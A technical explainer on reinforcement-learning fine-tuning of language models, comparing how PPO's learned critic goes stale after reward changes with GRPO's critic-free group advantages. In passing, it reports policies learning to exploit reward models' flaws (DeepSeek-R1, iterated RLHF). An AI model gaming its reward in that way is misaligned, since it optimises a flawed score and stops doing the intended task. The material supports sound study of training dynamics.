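# Stale value functions in PPO when rewards shift, and how group-relative advantages respond

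## How PPO and GRPO turn rewards into policy updates

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are reinforcement-learning algorithms for fine-tuning large language models. Both compare the reward for each of a model's responses with a reference value, then make responses with rewards above that value more probable and those with rewards below it less probable. In PPO, the reference value comes from a second neural network, called the value function or critic, which learns to predict rewards during training. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

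PPO's critic learns from past rewards. If the rewards change partway through training, the critic becomes stale: its predictions reflect the old rewards until it has trained on enough of the new ones. GRPO has no critic, which suggests that a change in rewards should disrupt PPO more, with the mean reward falling further and taking longer to recover. How plausible this is depends on how each algorithm uses rewards.

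### From a prompt to an update

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, that distribution is the policy. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the response so far, and the action as the next token. The next state is the current state with the new token appended.

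In each training step, the policy samples one or more responses to each prompt in a batch, a scoring procedure assigns every finished response a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters. The adjusted policy then generates the responses for the next step. Runs often go through thousands of batches or more, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook on training language models from human feedback.

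The reward usually comes from a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a neural network that learns from human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes training one to predict which output human labellers would prefer, then using PPO to train the InstructGPT models to maximise its score. A verifier applies a rule instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes checking answers to mathematics problems against reference answers, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and running code against test cases. The company, DeepSeek-AI, also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, but not for reasoning tasks, because policies learned to exploit the reward models' flaws.

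Many training runs also penalise the policy for drifting from a frozen reference model. PPO implementations usually subtract this penalty from the reward at each token, so the critic has to predict it too. GRPO instead adds it directly to the training objective. Apart from that penalty, the policy receives a single reward, after the last token.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the expected reward fastest. Algorithms estimate it from samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, give the usual estimator:

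$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_t(\theta)\right]$$

Here $p_t(\theta)$, often written $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ assigns to token $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\hat{\mathbb E}_t$ is an average over the sampled tokens. The gradient of the log-probability points towards parameters that make the token more likely. The weight $\hat A_t$ scales the step in that direction, and a negative weight reverses the step.

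The simplest weight is the reward itself, which gives the right gradient on average but a noisy one. Suppose that every response to a prompt scores either 10 or 11. Each sampled response then gets a strong push upwards, and the responses that score 11 get only a slightly stronger one, so the update depends mostly on which responses the policy happened to sample. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from every reward changes the weights to −0.5 and +0.5, which reflect only how the responses compare. A baseline changes the variance of the gradient but not its expected value, as long as it does not depend on the action being evaluated.

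A running average of all rewards so far will serve as a baseline, but it ignores the fact that some prompts are harder than others. The value function takes the state into account. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected future reward from state $s$ if the policy $\pi$ carries on from there, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation after the policy has taken action $a$. Their difference is the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

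An action has a positive advantage when it does better than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) notes that weighting by the true advantage gives the policy gradient estimate almost the lowest possible variance. The true advantage is unknown during training, so PPO and GRPO must each estimate it.

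### PPO

PPO samples a batch of responses with the current policy, estimates an advantage for every token, and then makes several passes of gradient updates over the same batch. With each pass the policy moves further from the one that wrote the responses, which PPO tracks with a probability ratio:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{p_t(\theta)}{p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ stands for the parameters of the policy that wrote the responses, so the ratio starts at 1. The objective that PPO maximises limits what the policy can gain by moving it:

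$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has grown by 20% if its advantage is positive, or shrunk by 20% if its advantage is negative. Taking the minimum keeps the gradient when the ratio has moved the wrong way, so later updates can correct the error. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0.

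Clipping matters less for language models, which start from a well-trained policy and change slowly. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) found in *Back to Basics* that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and that removing it made no meaningful difference to learning. In runs like theirs, the updates depend almost entirely on the advantages.

Those advantages come from the critic $V_\phi$, a network with its own parameters $\phi$ and usually about as large as the policy. It outputs one number at each token: its prediction of the reward still to come. The building block is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which compares successive predictions:

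$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models. Since the reward $R$ is given only at the last token $T$, the TD error at every earlier token is the change in the critic's prediction, $V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t)$. At token $T$, it is $R-V_\phi(s_T)$.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the subject of the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, combines these errors. One could estimate an advantage by counting the observed rewards over the next $k$ steps and letting the critic's prediction stand in for everything after that. GAE averages such estimates over all values of $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ each time, and the average simplifies to a sum:

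$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

At $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves $\hat A_t=R-V_\phi(s_t)$. The critic is then only a baseline, so its errors do not bias the gradient. At $\lambda=0$ only $\delta_t$ remains, so every token before the last gets its advantage from the critic's predictions alone. Using the critic's later predictions in place of observed rewards, called bootstrapping, lowers the variance but biases the gradient whenever the critic is inaccurate.

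When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the observed reward's weight in the advantage of token $t$ is $\lambda^{T-t}$, which shrinks with distance from the end of the response. At $\lambda=0.95$, the weight is about 0.006 at 100 tokens from the end and effectively zero at 1,000, so nearly all the signal for the early tokens of a long response comes from the critic. Some recent training recipes raise $\lambda$ as responses get longer. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha H)$ for a response of $H$ tokens, which keeps the observed reward's weight at the first token near $e^{-1/\alpha}$ regardless of length. With $\alpha=1.5$, that weight is about one half.

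The best $\lambda$ seems to depend on the task. In simulated robot locomotion, values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. For language models, the evidence favours 1. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-based 7B models on human-preference data with $\lambda$ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, the reward fell with each decrease in $\lambda$. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that, on a mathematics task, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at $\lambda=0.95$, the default in most open-source implementations, but came close to it at $\lambda=1$. Two PPO runs can therefore rely on their critics to very different degrees, so a stale critic could harm one much more than the other.

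The critic learns by regression. Its loss is the squared gap between its predictions and a target:

$$L^{\text{VF}}(\phi)=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\left(V_\phi(s_t)-\hat V_t\right)^2\right]$$

The simplest target $\hat V_t$ is the reward that followed. Another common choice adds the GAE estimate to the critic's earlier prediction, which mixes observed rewards with bootstrapped ones. The 2015 algorithm of Schulman and colleagues computes the advantages for a batch using the critic as it stood before training on that batch. They chose this order because updating the critic first would add bias. In the extreme case, a critic that had fitted the batch perfectly would leave TD errors of zero, and the policy would learn nothing. PPO therefore evaluates new responses with a critic that has seen only older ones, even when training is going well.

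Many implementations also normalise the advantages before the policy update, subtracting their mean over the whole batch and dividing by their standard deviation. This keeps update sizes steady when the reward scale varies.

### GRPO

GRPO dates from 2024. It keeps PPO's clipped objective and drops the critic. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, which receive rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$. Every token of response $i$ then gets the same group-relative advantage:

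$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The group mean is the baseline, and dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on a common scale. If every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, the version of its model that learned by reinforcement learning alone, on 32 questions per step with 16 responses to each.

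GRPO omits the critic for practical reasons. A critic is a second network of similar size to the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Predicting the final reward from half a response is also hard, especially for reasoning models, which may later revise or contradict what they wrote first. The drawback is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so a false start in a solution that ends correctly is credited as much as the step that corrected it.

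Two close relatives also take their baseline from the group's rewards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language models, compares each response with the mean of the others:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Dr. GRPO, from Liu and colleagues, omits the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, and also GRPO's division of the loss by response length:

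$$\hat A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

The RLOO advantage is exactly $G/(G-1)$ times the Dr. GRPO advantage, so for large groups the two nearly coincide.

### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a batch consists of four responses of equal length to one mathematics problem, a verifier scores them 1, 0, 0 and 1, and PPO's critic predicts 0.5 at every token. With $\lambda=1$, PPO subtracts 0.5 from each reward. The resulting advantages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so normalising doubles them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward of 0.5 and divides by its standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the same advantages.

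| Response | Reward | PPO (λ = 1) | PPO, normalised | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.67 |
| B | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| D | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.67 |

(Software that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$ would give ±0.87 for GRPO.)

With a lower $\lambda$, the advantages no longer match. A critic that predicts 0.5 throughout produces a TD error of zero at every token except the last, where the error is +0.5 or −0.5. With $\lambda=0.95$ and before any normalising, a token ten places from the end gets an advantage of about ±0.30, and a token a hundred places from the end gets about ±0.003. A more accurate critic could give more credit to the decisive step, which GRPO cannot do. If the critic's prediction for response A rose from 0.5 to 0.9 at the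 token that completed that step, that token would have a TD error of +0.4, and the last token would have the remaining +0.1.

At $\lambda=1$ the two methods agree only because the critic's prediction happens to equal the group's mean. The critic's 0.5 comes from regression over many earlier steps, on rewards for responses that earlier versions of the policy wrote. GRPO's 0.5 is the mean reward of four responses that the policy has just written, scored with the current reward, so it includes no rewards from earlier steps. It is a rough estimate, though, because a policy that solves the problem half the time will produce exactly two correct answers in only three out of eight groups of four.

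## What makes a value function stale

A critic trained by regression learns an average. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, show that the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the mean return from a state under the policy that wrote the responses. With a single reward at the end and no discounting, the critic's target at training step $k$ is

$$V_k(s)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)}\left[R_k(x,y)\right]$$

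Here $x$ is the prompt, $R_k$ is the reward function in use at step $k$, and $y$ is a complete response that the policy $\pi_k$ produces by continuing from state $s$. If rewards are 0 or 1, the target is the probability that the policy will finish correctly. The target changes whenever the policy or the reward function changes. New prompts give the critic different targets to predict but don't change the targets for old prompts.

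Staleness is the part of the critic's error that comes from this movement. Let $\bar V(s)$ be the average of the past targets that the critic learned from, weighted by how strongly each still influences its predictions. The error then splits in two:

$$V_\phi(s)-V_k(s)=\underbrace{V_\phi(s)-\bar V(s)}_{\text{fitting error}}+\underbrace{\bar V(s)-V_k(s)}_{\text{staleness}}$$

Suppose the policy solved a problem half the time while the critic was learning, and a stricter grader now rejects half of those solutions. The critic's target falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If the critic still predicts 0.55, its error is 0.30, of which 0.05 is fitting error and 0.25 is staleness. Every PPO run has a little staleness, because the policy changes at each step.

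### Errors with other causes

Many recent reports of bad critics in language-model training describe fitting error, one cause of which is poor initialisation. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, and in one run they did not pretrain the critic. Its explained variance, a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting a constant, started at −33.6, before any target had moved, and was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. In a later run, the critic had already trained for one pass over another set of tasks, and its explained variance settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also used different tasks and rewards, so the warm-up may not explain the whole difference. *EasyPPO* (2026) also describes a 30-step critic warm-up, and InstructGPT's critic started from the weights of a reward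 model.

Some critics fit badly however long they train. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) describes critics whose predictions stay almost flat along a response while the real chance of success rises and falls sharply. It attributes this to the squared-error loss, which penalises differences between token positions, and to redundant updates from similar neighbouring states. Wang and colleagues ruled out staleness as the explanation by freezing the policy, which kept the target fixed, and training critics on its responses. A standard critic correctly predicted whether the chance of success would rise or fall between two points in a response 50.5% of the time, about as often as guessing would. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) similarly compares two critic designs by fitting both to the same fixed value function until they converge, so any remaining error must come from the design.

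Sampling noise also contributes to the critic's measured error. Each response has one outcome, which serves as the training target for every state in it. If the true success probability is 0.5, each outcome differs from it by 0.5, so even a perfect critic has a mean squared error of 0.25. These errors go in both directions and average out over many responses. Staleness instead biases the errors on an affected state in one direction, and more samples from the new distribution do not remove that bias until the critic has learned from them.

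In principle, one could tell the causes of the critic's errors apart by freezing the policy, the reward function and the prompts while continuing to train the critic. Errors from staleness or poor initialisation would shrink, while errors from the critic's design would remain. A stale critic differs from a poorly initialised one only in that it was once accurate.

### What moves the target

A level shift in the reward function adds a constant to every reward, a scale shift multiplies every reward by a positive constant, and a ranking shift changes which of two responses scores higher. The constants may differ between prompts. Changes in the policy or the prompts don't change the score of a given response, but they change the average reward that the critic has to predict, much as a level shift would.

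| Change | Kind of shift | Prompts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Policy improves | Level, in expected reward only | Mainly those the policy solves some of the time |
| Prompt mix gets harder | Level, in average expected reward only | The new prompts |
| Reward model is retrained | Level, scale and ranking | All, by different amounts |
| Reward weights are rescheduled | Usually all three | Usually all |
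| Pass threshold is raised | Ranking, with a lower level | Those with scores near the threshold |
| Verifier is corrected | Ranking, usually with a change in level | Those with faulty checks |

Policy improvement is usually gradual. In Yang and colleagues' main run, the reward was the number of automatic checks the model's work passed, divided by 20. The mean reward rose from 0.250 to about 0.345 over the first 50 steps, then stayed between 0.34 and 0.36 for the remaining 60. If a critic had been accurate at the start and never updated, its estimates would have been about 0.1 too low by step 50, a drift of only 0.002 per step.

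A change of prompts can be much more abrupt. Yang and colleagues stored their 15,000 tasks in order of quality and reshuffled them for every pass so that rewards would not drift as quality changed. There was still one large jump, when their critic moved from its warm-up tasks to the main set and the reward function changed at the same time. The warm-up reward was 1 for a complete solution and 0 otherwise, while the main set's reward counted passed checks because many tasks were too hard for the model to complete. The team allowed two rounds of responses for recalibration.

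The same project shows how scale shifts can arise. Dividing by the highest count in each batch would have changed the scale at every step, so Yang and colleagues fixed the divisor at 20 to give the critic a consistent target. Scoring by the share of checks passed would have made the scale vary by task. Passing 2 of 4 checks earns 0.5 as a share but 0.1 as a count divided by 20, while passing 10 of 20 earns 0.5 either way. Switching from shares to counts during a run would therefore shift the scale a lot for some prompts and not at all for others.

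Retraining the reward model can shift level, scale and ranking at once. In iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect new comparisons between the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model on them, and then train the policy again. The usual reward model, named after Bradley and Terry, learns the probability that people prefer response $y_0$ to response $y_1$:

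$$P(y_0\succ y_1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\right)}$$

The preference probabilities depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant $b(x)$ to every reward for prompt $x$ leaves them unchanged. Two reward models can therefore agree on every comparison and still differ by a different constant on each prompt. Retraining the reward model may change the reward level the critic has to predict for every prompt, even if human preferences have not changed.

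Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process, each with 6,000 steps of PPO. A larger "gold" reward model replaced the human judges. Each round's new reward model started from the same base checkpoint with a random output layer, so its score levels were not tied to those of the previous round. Wolf and colleagues standardised the scores before comparing reward models, which removes differences in level and scale that a critic would still have to learn.

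Wolf and colleagues got their best results by restarting the policy from its original checkpoint in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round failed to recover after exploiting the second reward model's errors, and their mean gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This resembles slow recovery after a reward change, but the researchers attribute it to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after prolonged training, and their explanation does not involve the critic. Restarting also changes the critic's target, because the original policy earns less than the trained one. A critic kept through a restart would therefore have to fit both a different policy and a different reward.

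In iterated RLHF, the policy also influences how its own rewards will change. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that retraining pushes the reward model hardest to fit the responses the policy writes often, which are also the ones the critic has trained on most. The direction of the shift is hard to predict, because retraining may lower the reward for a trick the policy has discovered, or it may reinforce the error, which they call alignment collapse.

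The clearest case of rescheduled reward weights comes from outside language-model training. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model set the weights of a bonus added to the reward of a group of cooperating agents. When those weights changed every episode, the reward shifted faster than the value function could adapt. The bonus was only about 5% as large as the main reward, so the paper attributes the failure to the changes rather than to the bonus itself. However, the agents chose actions by estimated value, so errors in those estimates affected their behaviour more directly than a bad baseline does in PPO.

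For language models, an obvious weight to reschedule is the one on the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Changing it would move the target of any critic that has to predict the penalty. Changing a threshold has a different effect, because it can separate programs whose rewards used to tie. If a program must pass eight tests instead of six to earn a reward of 1, a program that passes seven drops to 0, while one that passes nine still earns 1.

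No published run seems to record what happened to a critic when developers corrected a verifier partway through training. Yang and colleagues did this kind of work before training, rejecting tasks with weak checks or hidden requirements. The effect on the critic's target can still be calculated. Suppose the answer key for one problem is wrong and the policy finds the right answer 80% of the time. Correcting the key raises the target for that problem, which is its expected reward, from at most 0.2 to 0.8 and leaves the targets for all other problems unchanged.

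### Policy gradients, value-based methods and changing rewards

Researchers dealt with changing rewards before they applied these methods to language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a policy and a reward model at the same time on Atari games and simulated robots, so the rewards kept changing. They wanted algorithms robust to these changes, so they chose policy-gradient methods, which had already worked on similar problems. They also normalised the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, because human comparisons do not determine the rewards' absolute level. Normalising removes an overall shift in level or scale, but not a shift that differs between states. *B-Pref* (2021) gives the same reason for using policy gradients and reimplements the method with PPO.

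The alternative was a value-based method such as Q-learning, which chooses actions by comparing their learned values, so outdated values lead directly to outdated behaviour. In a policy-gradient method, an outdated critic distorts the updates, but the policy does not use it to choose actions. Reward changes can therefore still affect training in advantage actor-critic, one of the two algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used, because it trains a critic.

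Value-based methods later turned out to cope with changing rewards also. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists several successes from 2018 onwards. These methods reuse stored experience, and one solution was to rescore all of it whenever the reward model changed. Rescoring updates the training data, but the value function must still learn from it. PPO normally discards its responses after each step and has few old rewards to correct, so the delay comes mainly from the critic's learning. The survey also mentions P3O, an alternative to PPO that has no value function and, unlike PPO, provably behaves the same under equivalent reward functions.

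### Old responses in asynchronous training

In recent work on language models, "staleness" more often refers to the age of the responses. Asynchronous training systems generate responses on some machines while others update the policy, so a response may come from a policy that is several versions old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measures this lag in policy updates. If version 10 of the policy generated a token and the trainer uses it at version 14, the lag is 4. Some of the lag builds up while the response is being generated, and the rest while the finished response waits in a queue.

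When Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, allowing larger lags slowed early learning, most clearly with a limit of 8 updates. Their runs used DAPO, a critic-free relative of GRPO, so policy staleness can slow training even without a critic. Conversely, a change in the reward function leaves the critic with outdated predictions even in a synchronous run, where every response is fresh.

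*COPC* (Hu, Zhou et al., 2026) studies how old responses distort advantages. PPO's probability ratio can correct for an older policy having chosen a particular token. But the token's advantage also depends on the rest of the response, which the older policy also wrote. The paper calls this mismatch advantage staleness. For example, if the older policy never recovered from a certain slip but the current one usually would, the old response still makes the slip look unrecoverable. A critic trained on such responses also learns the value of the older policy.

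Their method, COPC, corrects for this by reweighting the later TD errors:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}\,\bar\rho_j\,\delta_j$$

The weight $\bar\rho_j$ is the ratio between the current policy's probability for token $j$ and the older policy's, clipped to an interval around 1. The critic's training target is a similar sum. Without clipping, that target would match the current policy's value on average but could vary wildly. Clipping reduces this variation, but the target then matches the value of a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one. COPC also drops a token from the policy update if its ratio is too far from 1. In most cases, strengthening one of these two corrections worked best when Hu and colleagues weakened the other.

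To isolate the advantage correction, they removed it and kept everything else.

| Average score | Asynchronous PPO | COPC without advantage correction | COPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with tools | 43.63 | 48.11 | 50.29 |
| Search questions | 37.40 | 40.80 | 44.57 |

On the search task, the version without the correction also deteriorated sharply late in training, while full COPC remained stable. On a mathematics benchmark, full COPC's final accuracy was about the same at a lag of 64 updates as at 8.

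These gains concern changes in the policy. The ratios compare two policies and contain no information about rewards, so they cannot correct a critic after the reward function changes. They can even make the advantages depend more on the critic. The critic's intermediate predictions cancel in ordinary GAE at $\gamma=\lambda=1$, but in COPC's sum they cancel only if all the weights equal 1. Otherwise, each later prediction keeps a weight equal to the difference between two neighbouring ratios.

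### Explained variance and mean error

A common way to monitor a critic is to compute its explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for. Yang and colleagues use the standard formula:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}\left[\hat R-V_\phi(s)\right]}{\operatorname{Var}\left[\hat R\right]}$$

Here $\hat R$ is the observed return from state $s$, and the variances are computed over all tokens in a batch. A negative value means that subtracting the critic's prediction makes the advantages noisier than subtracting a constant would.

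The numerator is the variance of the errors, which does not change when the same constant is added to every error. If every error is exactly 0.5, their variance is zero and the explained variance is 1. For example, a critic might correctly predict returns of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for four prompts, and the rewards might then change before it can learn.

| Change | New returns | Mean error (prediction minus return) | Explained variance |
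|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| All lower by 0.5 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | +0.5 | 1 |
| All doubled | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| All halved | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Order reversed | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0 | −3 |

Explained variance is unaffected by the level shift, and the mean error is unaffected by the reversal, so both need to be tracked during training. Using the mean squared error instead of the error variance in the explained variance formula combines the two, because the mean squared error equals the variance plus the square of the mean error. With this change, the critic in the second row scores −4.

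In Yang and colleagues' results, the critic's explained variance was positive from the first logged step after the move from pass-or-fail rewards to counted checks. This suggests that the critic could already tell promising work from unpromising work on the new tasks. Its predictions could still have been consistently too high or too low, because explained variance doesn't detect a constant error.

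Level shifts that differ between prompts lower explained variance, but they may cancel out in the batch's mean error. Computing the mean error separately for each source or difficulty of prompt reveals them. An accurate critic can also have low explained variance. If the policy solves every prompt half the time, a critic that predicts 0.5 at the start of each response has an explained variance of 0 there, because all the remaining variation is chance. A sudden change in either measure at the step where the rewards changed is better evidence of staleness than the measure's value at any one step.

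## How quickly a critic catches up

A stale critic recovers by training on responses that carry the new rewards. The speed of recovery depends on how much of its error the critic removes at each update, where one update means all of its training on one batch. Suppose this share is a constant, $\eta$. If a change in rewards moves the target by $\Delta$ and the target then stays put, the error after $k$ updates is

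$$e_k=\Delta(1-\eta)^k$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the error halves in about 7 updates and falls by 90% in about 22. In the earlier example of a stricter grader, where the target dropped from 0.5 to 0.25, the critic's estimate would be about 0.12 too high after 7 updates and 0.025 too high after 22. The errors over the whole recovery add up to $\Delta/\eta$, the same total as an error of $\Delta$ lasting ten updates.

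The critic never fully catches up with a target that moves by $d$ at every update. Each update removes a share $\eta$ of the existing error, and the target's next move adds $d$, so the error settles at $d/\eta$. At $\eta=0.1$, a drift of 0.005 per update leaves a lasting error of about 0.05, and the drift of 0.002 per step in Yang and colleagues' main run would leave an error of 0.02.

| Share of error removed per update (η) | Updates to halve a jump | Updates to remove 90% | Lag at a drift of 0.005 |
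|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 35 | 114 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 45 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 22 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 7 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.01 |

A large $\eta$ makes the critic respond to random variation in recent samples as well as real changes. Suppose the policy solves a prompt half the time and the critic trains on one response to it per update. Chance alone would then give the prediction a standard deviation of about 0.11 at $\eta=0.1$ and 0.29 at $\eta=0.5$. For a drift of 0.005, raising $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag by 0.04 but increases this standard deviation by much more.

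Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, derive a similar trade-off for PPO itself. They bound the average squared distance between the critic's parameters and the best-fitting ones, which move as the policy changes. The bound includes a sampling-noise term that grows with the critic's step size $\beta$, and a moving-target term that grows with $(\alpha/\beta)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the policy's step size. The moving-target term is the square of the lag in the simple model, since a faster policy raises $d$ and a faster critic raises $\eta$.

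The proof requires a fixed reward function and a critic able to represent the true values, among other conditions. A reward change would act like a restart with a large initial error. Su and colleagues also warn against inferring a universal rule from their result, such as setting the critic's learning rate to five to ten times the policy's.

Treating $\eta$ as constant is a simplification, because a neural network corrects some errors faster than others. It can fit a shift common to all prompts by changing a single output bias, but a shift that differs between prompts requires changes to what the network computes from each one. The usual optimiser, Adam, divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so a tenfold error does not produce a tenfold step. After a big jump, the critic may therefore correct something closer to a fixed amount per step than a fixed fraction of the remaining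 error. The constant-$\eta$ model also leaves out that a bad baseline can alter how the policy learns, which moves the critic's target again.

### What sets the rate

The critic's learning rate most directly controls how quickly it catches up. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), which describes PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model, sets the critic's rate at $1.65\times10^{-6}$, 3.3 times the policy's $5\times10^{-7}$. The scale of the rewards matters too. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues found that normalising the critic's targets, the idea behind PopArt, was crucial on two of five simulated robotics tasks, helped slightly on two and did significant harm on the fifth. They were unsure why, but suspected that normalisation changes how fast the critic fits.

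If the critic takes four steps per batch and each removes 2.6% of the remaining error, together they remove 10%. *EasyPPO* splits each batch of responses into four parts and takes one critic step on each. It also limits the size of the gradient at every step so that a few extreme responses cannot dominate the update. After a reward jump, the critic's errors are large on most responses, so the limit also slows a correction that the critic needs.

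The strength of the training signal changes during recovery as well. For a critic with a linear output layer, *EasyPPO* shows that the expected squared gradient at a state is proportional to

$$\left(V_\phi(s)-\mathbb E[R\mid s]\right)^2+\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s)$$

The first term is the squared prediction error and the second is the noise in the rewards. On a problem that the policy solves half the time, the noise term is 0.25. An error of 0.5 just after a jump contributes as much as the noise, but an error that has shrunk to 0.05 contributes a hundredth as much. The critic can therefore learn most of a change quickly and still need many samples to remove the remaining error.

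How often a prompt returns matters most when rewards change by different amounts on different prompts. The coding runs in *EasyPPO* draw 16 of 200 problems per batch, so each problem returns about every 12 updates. If each visit, with its 32 responses, halved the remaining error specific to that problem, removing 90% of the error would take four visits, or about 50 updates. The mathematics runs draw 32 problems per batch from a set of roughly 17,000. One pass through that set would take about 530 updates, but training lasts 200 to 300.

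In a run that short, where no problem repeats, correcting one problem's answer key could hardly leave a stale prediction, because the critic would never have trained on that problem with the wrong key. Its predictions would go stale because of changes that affect many problems, and it could learn about those changes from any of the affected problems.

Long responses help the critic catch up less than their token counts suggest, because all the tokens share one reward and neighbouring states look alike. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* reports that training the critic on just three well-separated states per response produced better policies. In *Not All Transitions Matter*, Basnet (2026) dropped a random quarter of the data from each update and matched ordinary PPO's reward on five small control tasks. The number of distinct responses and prompts is probably a better guide to $\eta$ than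 the number of tokens.

None of the language-model runs covered here has a reported $\eta$, but developers could estimate it during a critic warm-up. The policy does not change then, so they could get a rough value from how fast the critic's mean error falls. At $\eta=0.1$, a 30-step warm-up like the one in *EasyPPO* would remove 96% of the initial error.

### Value-loss clipping

Many PPO implementations also restrict how far the critic's predictions can move on one batch. They replace the squared error with

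$$L^{\text{VF-CLIP}}=\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\max\left(\left(V_\phi(s_t)-\hat V_t\right)^2,\ \left(\text{clip}(V_\phi(s_t),\,V_{\text{old}}(s_t)-\epsilon_v,\,V_{\text{old}}(s_t)+\epsilon_v)-\hat V_t\right)^2\right)\right]$$

Here $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction before training on the batch. Once a prediction has moved more than $\epsilon_v$ towards its target, the second squared error is larger and no longer depends on the critic's parameters, so the gradient for that state is zero. This limits the prediction only loosely, because training on other states can push it further and one large step can overshoot the limit. If the critic takes only one step per batch, clipping has no effect, because the prediction starts that step at $V_{\text{old}}$.

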